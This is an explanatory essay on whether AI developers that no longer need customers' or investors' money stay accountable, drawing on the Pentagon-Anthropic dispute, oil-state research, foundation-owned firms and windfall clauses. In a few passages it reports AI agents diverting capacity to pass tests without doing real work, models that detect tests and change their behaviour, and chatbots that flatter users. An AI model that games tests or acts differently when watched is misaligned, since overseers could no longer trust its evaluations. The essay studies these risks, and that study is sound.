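| Humain's investment in xAI | $3 billion | 14 days |
| MGX's reported share of Stargate | $7 billion | 32 days |
| China's national AI fund | $8.2 billion | 37 days |
| US stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | 41 days |
| Gulf capital available, by Amodei's 2025 estimate | $100 billion | 15 months |

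None of these sums would let a developer as large as OpenAI do without customers. A smaller one such as Zhipu could operate on state money for much longer. A large state could also spend far more. The US defence budget, for example, is more than ten times what OpenAI spends.

Chinese companies cannot take rescue for granted either. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company majority-owned by a state university, defaulted on its bonds in 2020. It survived after state-backed investors took it over, but its chairman lost control of the company and in 2025 received a suspended death sentence for corruption.

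### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The cases so far concern state support, but in 2026 the US government showed how much it could take away from a developer that barely needed government money.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The full amount would average $100 million a year, about 0.7% of the $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported the following February. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) states that American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

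That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The argument was therefore largely about who should set the limits.

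On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation that allows the department to exclude a supplier from its systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

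On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That would have covered a defence contractor that used Claude only for payroll.

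The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company told the court that, if the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars. A $3 billion loss would have been 30 times the contract's yearly value.

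On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a risk. The same day, the Pentagon official who had written the case against the company emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they never signed it. OpenAI had already taken a Pentagon contract, which set off the consumer boycott.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. An older procurement law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under it.

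In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security only days before calling it a threat, and that officials were still discussing how to use its Mythos model. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin struck down the designation under the older law and called Hegseth's order to contractors a "secondary boycott" that he had no authority to impose. But she stressed that the Pentagon could still choose its own suppliers.

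The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier could be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

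Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September, for reasons explained in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They held that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the person's motive. Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. They also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern that an over-restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

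Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as requiring deception or subversion, and an openly stated limit on use is neither. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed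 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run for it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work off Claude. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military.

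### Does a backed developer escape accountability?

The US government provided less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but it could threaten billions of dollars because it tried to make others withdraw their money too, which a private customer can't do. That made Hegseth's order a far bigger threat than the ChatGPT boycott, which could have cost OpenAI at most $600 million a year. The order also pushed in the opposite direction from the boycott, punishing a developer for refusing surveillance.

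Anthropic sold to the state but did not depend on it for funding, so the case is only indirect evidence about state-backed developers. But if a contract worth 0.7% of revenue gave the Pentagon this much leverage, the case suggests that a developer that got half its income from the state, or relied on the state to guarantee its debts, would find it very hard to refuse the state anything.

Some would welcome state backing, because a government can hold a company accountable better than scattered subscribers can. It can inspect a model, question executives under oath and cancel a contract. Officials in a democracy also answer to voters, unlike Amodei and Altman. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot rely on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful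 uses. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

Voters, however, are a weak check on this kind of decision. They choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and much of what the military does with AI is secret. In 2026, judges did more than voters to limit what the government could do to Anthropic, though the judges disagreed with each other. The rulers of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia and China face no competitive national elections, so a developer that relied on their money would answer to funders that ordinary people cannot vote out.

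On a pessimistic reading, state backing frees a developer from everyone except the state. Customers and investors lose their influence, as they did over the state firms Kornai described, and the state may have reasons not to use the influence it gains. If it owns a tenth of a developer and a new safety rule would cut the developer's value by $100 billion, the state's stake would lose $10 billion. A government that also relies on the developer for weapons or intelligence has even more reason to avoid a fight over safety, and can keep the public from learning about problems.

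Which reading fits better depends on how much the state wants from the developer and how many other developers it could use instead. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months. If one developer had much better AI than the rest, the state would also depend on that developer, and might pay for a system it could not do without.

Customers might restrain a reckless developer by leaving, but their money also gives a cautious one some protection when it refuses a government's terms. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because nearly all its revenue came from elsewhere, and its business customers mostly stayed while the courts considered the case.

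## What happened to other bodies that stopped depending on payers?

Some governments have for decades drawn most of their income from a resource such as oil and relied much less on taxing their people. Many of these governments, known as rentier states, have neglected or repressed their people. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that whoever controls highly capable AI will have similar incentives.

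Researchers have studied oil states for longer than any other body that stopped depending on payers, but a state is not much like a company. Two closer comparisons are large companies, mostly in northern Europe, owned by foundations that almost never sell their shares, and grant-making foundations, which have no customers or investors.

### From oil money to AI money

Drago and Laine start from the claim that governments and companies look after people because people make them money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government funded by taxes collects more if its people are educated and productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. If its money comes from oil instead, it needs only enough skilled people to extract the oil and get it to a port.

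AI that can replace workers would extend this to other countries and companies. Governments could tax AI companies instead of wages, and employers could buy AI instead of training staff, so neither would earn anything by investing in people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the developers become "the new rentiers", taking a share of the whole economy by selling AI to the companies and governments that replace workers with it.

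Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the problem with oil. Oil runs out, which gives even a selfish ruler some reason to develop other industries. Oil also takes people to manage and defend. AI and robots could replace many of the officials and soldiers a ruler now has to keep loyal.

The developers in this argument no longer need ordinary people's money, but they still need companies and governments as customers. Oil states are in a similar position. They can do without their taxpayers but still need foreign buyers, who seldom ask how the seller treats its citizens. A company that has replaced its staff with AI may show as little interest in the developer's safety tests.

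Drago and Laine describe two main ways states have escaped the resource curse. The first is through strong institutions. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The second is to diversify the economy, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, so that the state needs productive people again. Drago and Laine think diversifying will be less attractive to a state that gets its income from AI, because AI won't run out.

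Drago and Laine are even more doubtful about a third way, in which rulers share the money because they fear a revolt. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, then kept the same autocrat for decades, and each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler feared an uprising. Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler can stop sharing once the danger passes, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove the danger.

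The comparison still counts against the simplest version of the argument, because the two rulers had about the same income from the same kind of source, but only one of them built hospitals.

### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil exports, as a share of a country's economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. The test controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

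A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the rentier idea, since farming employs far more people and most of its revenue goes to private producers instead of the state. Oil also lowered scores more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would cut the score by 0.93 points if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

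Ross also looked for the reasons behind oil's effect on democracy. Governments that got more of their money from taxes on incomes, profits and sales became more democratic, and oil exporters spent more on their armies. But allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and allowing for military spending by 6%. The measures were crude, but the results give only modest support to the most important step in Drago and Laine's argument, that a government stops answering to its people when it doesn't tax them.

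A bigger problem is that countries with oil differ from countries without it in more ways than any list of controls can cover. One solution is to compare each country only with itself as its oil income changes. Ross did this and reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically reliable.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) makes that kind of comparison with data going back to 1800. Its main test covered 163 countries up to 2006 and found no sign that more oil made a country less democratic. If anything, more oil made countries slightly more democratic. Among 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals, democracy and resource income moved in opposite directions in only eight, rose and fell together in 19, and showed no clear pattern in 26.

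In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data. One of their two objections was that Haber and Menaldo examined the 53 countries without a comparison group. Many oil states did become more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratised much faster.

The second objection was that most of those two centuries provide little evidence about oil states. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person in a year, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profit. Governments then seized the oil fields or renegotiated the contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of the profit rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

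The table shows how often countries became democratic before and after that change. The last column converts the yearly rate into the chance of a transition within 20 years.

| Period and group | Chance in one year | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, under $100 of oil per person | 1.67% | 29% |
| 1940–1980, over $100 of oil per person | 1.74% | 30% |
| 1981–2002, under $100 of oil per person | 3.70% | 53% |
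| 1981–2002, over $100 of oil per person | 1.56% | 27% |
| 1981–2002, over $500 of oil per person | 0.74% | 14% |

After 1980, oil states kept becoming democratic at about the old rate while the rate elsewhere more than doubled. So oil seems to have protected dictatorships during a period when many others fell. The gap also appears when Andersen and Ross compare each country with itself, but its size depends on which year they treat as the break. A typical rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Even with the 1984 break, oil explains only about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries. They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

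*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tracked 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points compared with the general trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points if the peak came after 1980. Protests began to grow and elections became more competitive around the peak, and government revenue started falling a year later. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. This is evidence that dependence can restore accountability, but it offers little reassurance if Drago and Laine are right that AI income won't run out.

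Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth harms democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy worldwide, though the link varied a lot between regions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the harm is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and that oil may even have helped some new democracies survive. Oil producers in Latin America, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia.

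In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) later emphasised the conclusion that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. The most defensible claim is this narrow one, that oil tends to keep their existing rulers in power, which is different from turning good governments into bad ones.

### What would have to be true of a company?

A company that no longer needs someone's subscription has less power over them than a government that no longer needs their taxes. The government can still jail them, draft them or take their land, while the company can only ignore them or stop serving them. That may be serious if they rely on its AI for their work, or if its conduct affects them whether or not they are customers.

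The oil findings could apply only to a developer that kept most of the money its AI made. Oil seems to have strengthened rulers only after they took the profits from foreign oil companies. AI developers today look more like the oil states of the 1950s, before that change, since they pay much of their income to chip makers and data-centre owners, and competition passes many of the savings from AI on to customers.

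A body's independence from its payers also matters only if those payers restrained it effectively beforehand. Ross describes the theory that parliaments in England and France gained power because kings needed taxes. Customers have never had that much power over AI developers. QuitGPT won a few changes to one contract, so a developer that no longer needed subscribers would be escaping a fairly weak restraint.

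Rulers with oil money also buy supporters and pay soldiers to weaken anyone else who might restrain them. A developer can hire lobbyists, fund candidates and employ its potential critics, but it has no police. The industry's losses in the November ballots on data centres suggest that money has limited influence when voters object to something near their homes.

The biggest difference between a developer and an oil-rich autocrat, who usually appoints the judges, is that the developer answers to courts it doesn't control and to a government that can tax or regulate it. These checks would weaken if the government came to depend on the developer's taxes, as Drago and Laine expect. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. If that share rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, the government would itself become a rentier, with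 the developer as its main source of income, and officials would have good reason to protect the developer from anyone who wanted to slow it down.

The British East India Company acquired the powers of a state. It already had an army in Bengal when the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there in 1765. A famine that began in 1769 killed a large part of the population, but the Company kept collecting, and its governor reported that net revenue was higher in 1771 than in 1768. Londoners who bought its tea had no practical way to stop this. Parliament gained leverage when the Company ran short of cash and asked for a loan. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed a law that put the Company's rule in India under closer supervision.

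### Companies that foundations own

A modern company can be free of pressure from investors. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science. The foundation later became the owner of his brewery, and it now has a majority of the votes in Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through a holding company that has about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes. Other shareholders in either company can sell their shares, but they cannot replace the board or give control to a hostile bidder.

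Economists who shared Friedman's view of takeovers would expect such companies to do badly, because nobody watching the managers stands to gain personally. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has spent much of his career testing this prediction. In 2004, he and Caspar Rose compared companies listed in Copenhagen and found that those controlled by foundations did no worse than the others on share returns, profits and market value, and possibly better.

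In 2018, Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned firms in Denmark rarely changed owners, replaced their managers less often than other firms and borrowed less. These foundation-owned firms also scored higher on an index of long-term decision-making and survived longer.

Some of that advantage may have existed before the foundations did. A founder usually gives a foundation a company that is already successful, and a company whose owner refuses to sell is less likely to disappear in a merger. The results do show that a company can remain well run for decades without the threat of investors leaving. But Thomsen and colleagues mostly measured financial health and stability, so their results don't show whether such a company treats outsiders better.

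Insulin prices suggest that control by a charitable foundation may not make a company noticeably gentler on customers than its rivals. For years, Novo Nordisk, which is controlled by such a foundation, raised its American list prices roughly in step with Eli Lilly and Sanofi, which have ordinary shareholders. In March 2023 it announced cuts of up to 75%, about two weeks after Lilly announced its own. All three companies were under political pressure, and a coming change in the rules of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, would have made high list prices costly.

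Customers can still hurt a company like this. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing buyers of its weight-loss drugs to Lilly and to cheaper copies, and its shares had fallen by more than half in a year. The company replaced its chief executive in May and announced 9,000 job cuts in September. In October the foundation disagreed with the board over how quickly to change its membership, and the chair and six other directors left.

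The foundation reacted strongly because the company's dividends fund its grants. It therefore values each dollar highly, even though none of its trustees gets rich from the dividends, so w is high in the inequality p × L × w > B. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has no share in the company's profits. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was responding to lost sales, though, and it might respond much less to customers who objected to something profitable.

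Even foundations that control companies sometimes want investors' money. The Carlsberg Foundation once had to own more than half of Carlsberg's shares, which limited how many new shares the company could sell. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter to require only a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help buy part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

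### Foundations with nobody to please

A grant-making foundation lives on an endowment, a fund of investments that usually came from one rich donor, and gives the income away. The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that such a foundation escapes both of the usual forms of accountability, to the market and to voters. It has no customers to lose or investors to satisfy, and voters can't remove its trustees because nobody elects them.

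The people who receive a foundation's grants could tell it when it is wrong, but they are the least likely to do so. By Emerson's measure, they depend on the foundation far more than it depends on them, because it can easily find other applicants. Reich adds that, through tax breaks for donors, the public helps pay for choices it has no say in, and that a foundation can follow a dead donor's wishes indefinitely.

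Americans worried from the start about foundations that didn't depend on payers. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, his advisers offered to cap its size at $100 million, limit how long it could exist, and let a group of public officials and university presidents reject its trustees. Congress still refused, but in 1913 New York State granted a charter without those limits.

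Reich thinks foundations can justify their freedom from payers, but only by using it for risky, long-term work that others won't do. Companies have to sell something soon, and politicians have to win the next election, so neither has much reason to pay for an experiment that might take 30 years and fail, but a foundation can pay for one.

The record is mixed. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research that produced a yellow fever vaccine, but also funded eugenics research in Germany. In a more recent and less extreme case, the Gates Foundation gave $212 million to a $575 million programme that aimed to improve American schools by changing how they judged and rewarded teachers. In 2018 the research organisation RAND found that the programme had not achieved its goals for students. The foundation had helped to fund the evaluation and allowed its publication, but no customer or investor could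 have made it do so.

American law places some limits on private foundations. They must spend about 5% of their investments each year and publish an annual return. They can't back candidates for office or make deals that enrich their insiders, and they are mostly barred from lobbying. In most cases a foundation and its insiders together can't hold more than 20% of a company's voting shares, so Novo Nordisk's structure would generally be illegal in the United States. State attorneys general can also sue foundations, as New York's did in 2018 against Donald Trump's foundation, which had to close.

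These rules prevent theft and hoarding better than they prevent bad judgment, and nobody can sue a foundation merely for being wrong. A foundation that earns 7% a year and spends 5% grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years, whether or not its grants do any good.

### Why some behaved better than others

The clearest difference among oil states is the institutions they had before the oil money came. Drago and Laine report that Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found evidence of a resource curse in 100 developing countries when they did not account for earlier institutions that promote democracy, which suggests that those institutions explain at least part of the curse.

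Comparisons between countries can never fully separate the effects of oil from those of history, so the best evidence comes from within Brazil. A 1997 law shares out royalties from offshore oil by a formula based on the position of each municipality's coastline, its population and the oil price. Mayors cannot influence any of these, and the wells are too far out to sea to affect the local economy in other ways. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compared about 950 municipalities and found that the windfalls helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where local institutions were weak. Those mayors used the money to hire more public employees, spend more on administration and run bigger campaigns.

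Strong institutions here means councils, courts and auditors that can catch a mayor misusing money. They can do this even when the money doesn't come from taxpayers. A regulator or court should likewise be able to oversee an AI developer that no longer needs money from customers or investors, provided the developer cannot buy its way around them. Institutions can also be bad before the money arrives. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll trace the threats to democracy in Guyana, a new oil producer, mainly to winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and to politicians with little commitment to democracy.

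A legal purpose helps restrain an organization if the people in charge can't easily change it. Danish foundations that own companies need official permission to alter their charters, and a regulator can remove their board members. OpenAI faced a similar check when it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could remove its cap on investors' earnings in 2025. They obtained commitments on safety and on keeping the company under the control of its non-profit parent. A purpose can also be too vague to restrain much. For example, a foundation devoted to "advancing science" can't let its managers steal the endowment, but it can make almost any grant.

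The bodies that behaved better also usually still needed somebody. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it never stopped depending on its taxpayers and is a weaker exception to the rentier argument than it appears. Novo Nordisk needs patients and insurers. Oman's ruler needed to avoid a revolt, which was enough to produce good hospitals but not free elections. What a body still needs affects how it behaves. A developer that depended only on a chip maker would have to pay its bills on time, but that dependence would give it no extra reason to be careful with the public.

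Grant-making foundations come closest to depending on nobody, and not all of them behave badly. Their conduct depends heavily on their trustees, and the public can do little if the trustees choose badly. But their mistakes are usually limited to spending money on the wrong thing. A developer that no longer needed payers would have the same freedom and a far more powerful technology.

Norway had been an independent democracy for more than 60 years when it found its first big oil field in 1969. OpenAI, founded in 2015, rewrote its most important rules within ten years. If a developer's income from AI arrives soon, the institutions old enough to have a proven record will be the courts and legislatures of the countries where it operates.

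## What would be lost if exit stopped working, and what could replace it?

Exit gives people influence in proportion to the money they can take away. A business that spends $10 million a year with an AI developer has as much of this influence as about 42,000 people paying $20 a month. Someone who has never paid the developer has none, even if a criminal uses its model to break into their hospital's computers.

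Customers would therefore lose the most if exit stopped working. They would lose the kind of pressure that helped bring back GPT-4o and that wins businesses lower prices. Outsiders would lose less, because exit protects them only when customers or investors choose to act on their behalf, as QuitGPT's supporters did over surveillance. Those customers also have to know what the developer is doing, and although OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, no developer is likely to announce that it cut a safety test short.

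### Can buyers tell which AI is safer?

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that buyers and investors mostly can't tell a careful AI company from a careless one, because both can publish much the same principles and descriptions of their safety work. The economist George Akerlof called this kind of market a "market for lemons", after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one.

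Suppose a carefully tested AI service costs $85 to supply and buyers would pay $100 for it, while a careless one costs $50 and buyers would pay $60. If half the services on sale are careful and buyers can't tell which, they will pay about $80. The careful developer loses $5 on every sale, so it cuts its testing or leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only careless services are left, the price falls to $60.

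Investors have the same difficulty. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14%, about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, but it suggests that some investors would reward caution if they could recognise it.

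Publishing more information helps less than one might expect. A developer that documents its model's weaknesses gives competitors, regulators and people suing it evidence to use against it, while a rival that stays quiet avoids this risk. AI models also increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour in response, so even honestly reported results can mislead.

The proposed remedy is for independent bodies to certify AI systems by what happens when people use them. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, may have an interest in that conclusion. Certificates could still make exit work better, because customers who care about safety would know which developers to leave. But certificates would do little to restrain a developer that could manage without those customers.

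### Do prices discipline AI?

Even well-informed buyers may not prevent a loss that falls on everybody. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which companies hand their computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and something its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without writing software that works. It chooses how much to divert, b, so as to maximise

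m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here A is the agent's total capacity, Π is the profit from the part it uses properly, and f(b) is its own reward for the unauthorised task. The remaining term, m, is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster that destroys output across the economy. As the agents together divert more capacity, the disaster becomes more likely and m falls.

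Diversion then affects an agent's incentives in two opposing ways. When agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarce. Companies want fewer workers to work alongside it, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. This gives an agent that cares about profit a reason to return to useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. But diversion also makes the disaster more likely, which lowers the profit people can expect to keep. The agent's reward for passing a test stays the same, so useful work becomes less attractive and the agent diverts more.

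If the second force is strong enough, the same economy can end up in very different states. In one of Pinter's illustrations, a disaster leaves people with 1% of output, and its probability is 1 − e^(−5X), where X is the share of capacity that agents divert. Three outcomes are possible, and the formula gives the figures in the last two columns.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of output people can expect to keep |
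|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The outcome depends on what the agents expect of one another. If they expect little diversion, useful work pays and most of them do it. If they expect disaster, they have little reason to do useful work. The middle outcome is unstable, since a small error in expectations pushes the economy towards one of the other two.

Investors in this model take the chance of disaster into account when they value a company, but they treat that chance as given because each is too small to change it noticeably. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and one company's new data centre makes it 0.01 percentage points more likely. The expected cost is $100 million, but a company that makes up a thousandth of the economy bears only $100,000 of it, so it will build the data centre for any profit above that.

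Partly for this reason, investors in the simplest version of the model build too much AI capacity, and people would be better off if all investors cut it slightly together. With two industries, the result can reverse, because more AI in one can raise prices in the other and draw its agents back to useful work.

To estimate the size of these effects, Pinter asked four large language models for plausible numbers. Their twelve central answers implied that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity, with a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of disaster in a year. These are AI models' guesses about AI, and two of the more pessimistic scenarios implied chances of 68% and 83%.

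The model is about AI agents that disobey a company's owners. It does not cover a human controller who knowingly takes a risk, and it does not let companies switch to a safer AI provider, a possibility Pinter leaves to future research. It therefore doesn't measure exit, but it does give a reason to doubt that even investors who understood the danger perfectly would restrain a developer from endangering everyone.

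### Would a developer behave better if it didn't need revenue?

Technology companies do some of their harm by trying to please customers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the software, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. None of these figures measures whether the person found connection. Papakonstantinou and colleagues think chatbots are repeating the pattern. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear gets better satisfaction scores, although its answers are less reliable.

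Exit can also push a developer to behave worse. Users who dislike being contradicted will leave the more honest chatbot, so a developer that needs their subscriptions is under pressure to make its chatbot less honest. A developer that didn't need the money could accept losing those users, or spend another six months on testing. This is roughly why Safe Superintelligence sells nothing, and OpenAI's December memo on revenue is a good example of the pressure Safe Superintelligence wanted to avoid.

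A developer free of this pressure has only its own intentions to guide it. Drago and Laine write that if one company or government comes to dominate through AI, and its leader is corrupt or hands over to someone who is, "there is no recourse". They add that arguing for personal power on public-spirited grounds, then using it selfishly, is one of the most typical human failings. Grant-making foundations have the same weakness on a smaller scale, and Anthropic's trust depends on people with no shares continuing to choose well.

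Nobody seems to have compared AI developers that need revenue with ones that don't. A useful study would follow the same developers before and after an unexpected change in their finances, much as the Brazilian study did with mayors and oil royalties. Comparing Safe Superintelligence with OpenAI would prove little, because founders who turn down revenue probably cared more about safety to begin with.

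If the need for revenue is the problem, developers that suddenly have plenty of cash should delay more releases over bad test results and drop features that keep people chatting longer than they want to. If intentions matter more, developers with the same financial freedom should behave very differently from one another, and each should change its conduct when its leaders change. Researchers would also need to know what developers do with models they never release. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 is a poor test, because the company planned the sale and still needs revenue to pay for its computing.

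A developer that no longer needs money from customers or investors would probably flatter users less and rush fewer releases, though it could still rush to beat a rival. But a controller who wants power more than money could use highly capable AI to do much greater harm that is harder to undo. Other restraints would therefore matter more if customers and investors could no longer restrain the developer by leaving.

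### Who could enforce a substitute?

The main proposals differ in who would enforce them and in how well they would work on a developer that no longer needed money.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Effect on a developer that needs no money |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to share windfall profits | Courts, if the beneficiary sues | None if it stops making profits |
| Public ownership of shares | Government, through votes and board seats | Votes still count, but dividends may stop |
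| Taxes on electricity or AI use | Tax authorities | Still raises money, but hardly affects conduct |
| Duty to offer access to models | A competition authority or regulator | Outsiders can use the AI but can't punish the developer by leaving |
| Licence that can be withdrawn | A regulator, with appeal to the courts | Strong, if it covers internal use |

### Promises to share a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise now to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a breakthrough that transformed the economy could produce them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that such promises could make a race to build AI less reckless, because the winner would keep less. Suppose winning is worth $1 trillion, a company has promised half of that to charity, and it values each dollar it donates as much as 60 cents it keeps. Winning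 is then worth $800 billion to the company, so it has less reason to take risks to win.

Companies could probably sign the Windfall Clause. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, there is no serious danger that directors would breach their duties to the company by signing. Enforcing the clause would be harder. In a 2020 critique later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape it. If the people who drafted the clause had $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much as they could.

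The most lopsided case Leike described was McDonald's libel suit against two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years while the company reportedly spent several million, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. A reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since even a trillion dollars can't buy much better arguments than those of the best lawyers. That is fair about courtrooms, but a company could also spend the money on changing the law.

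*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the idea under English law, describes more ordinary ways a developer could avoid paying. Until the windfall arrives, a judge may consider it too speculative to award much compensation. The developer could also sell its technology to a buyer who had made no such promise, and a court would not normally undo the sale if the buyer acted in good faith.

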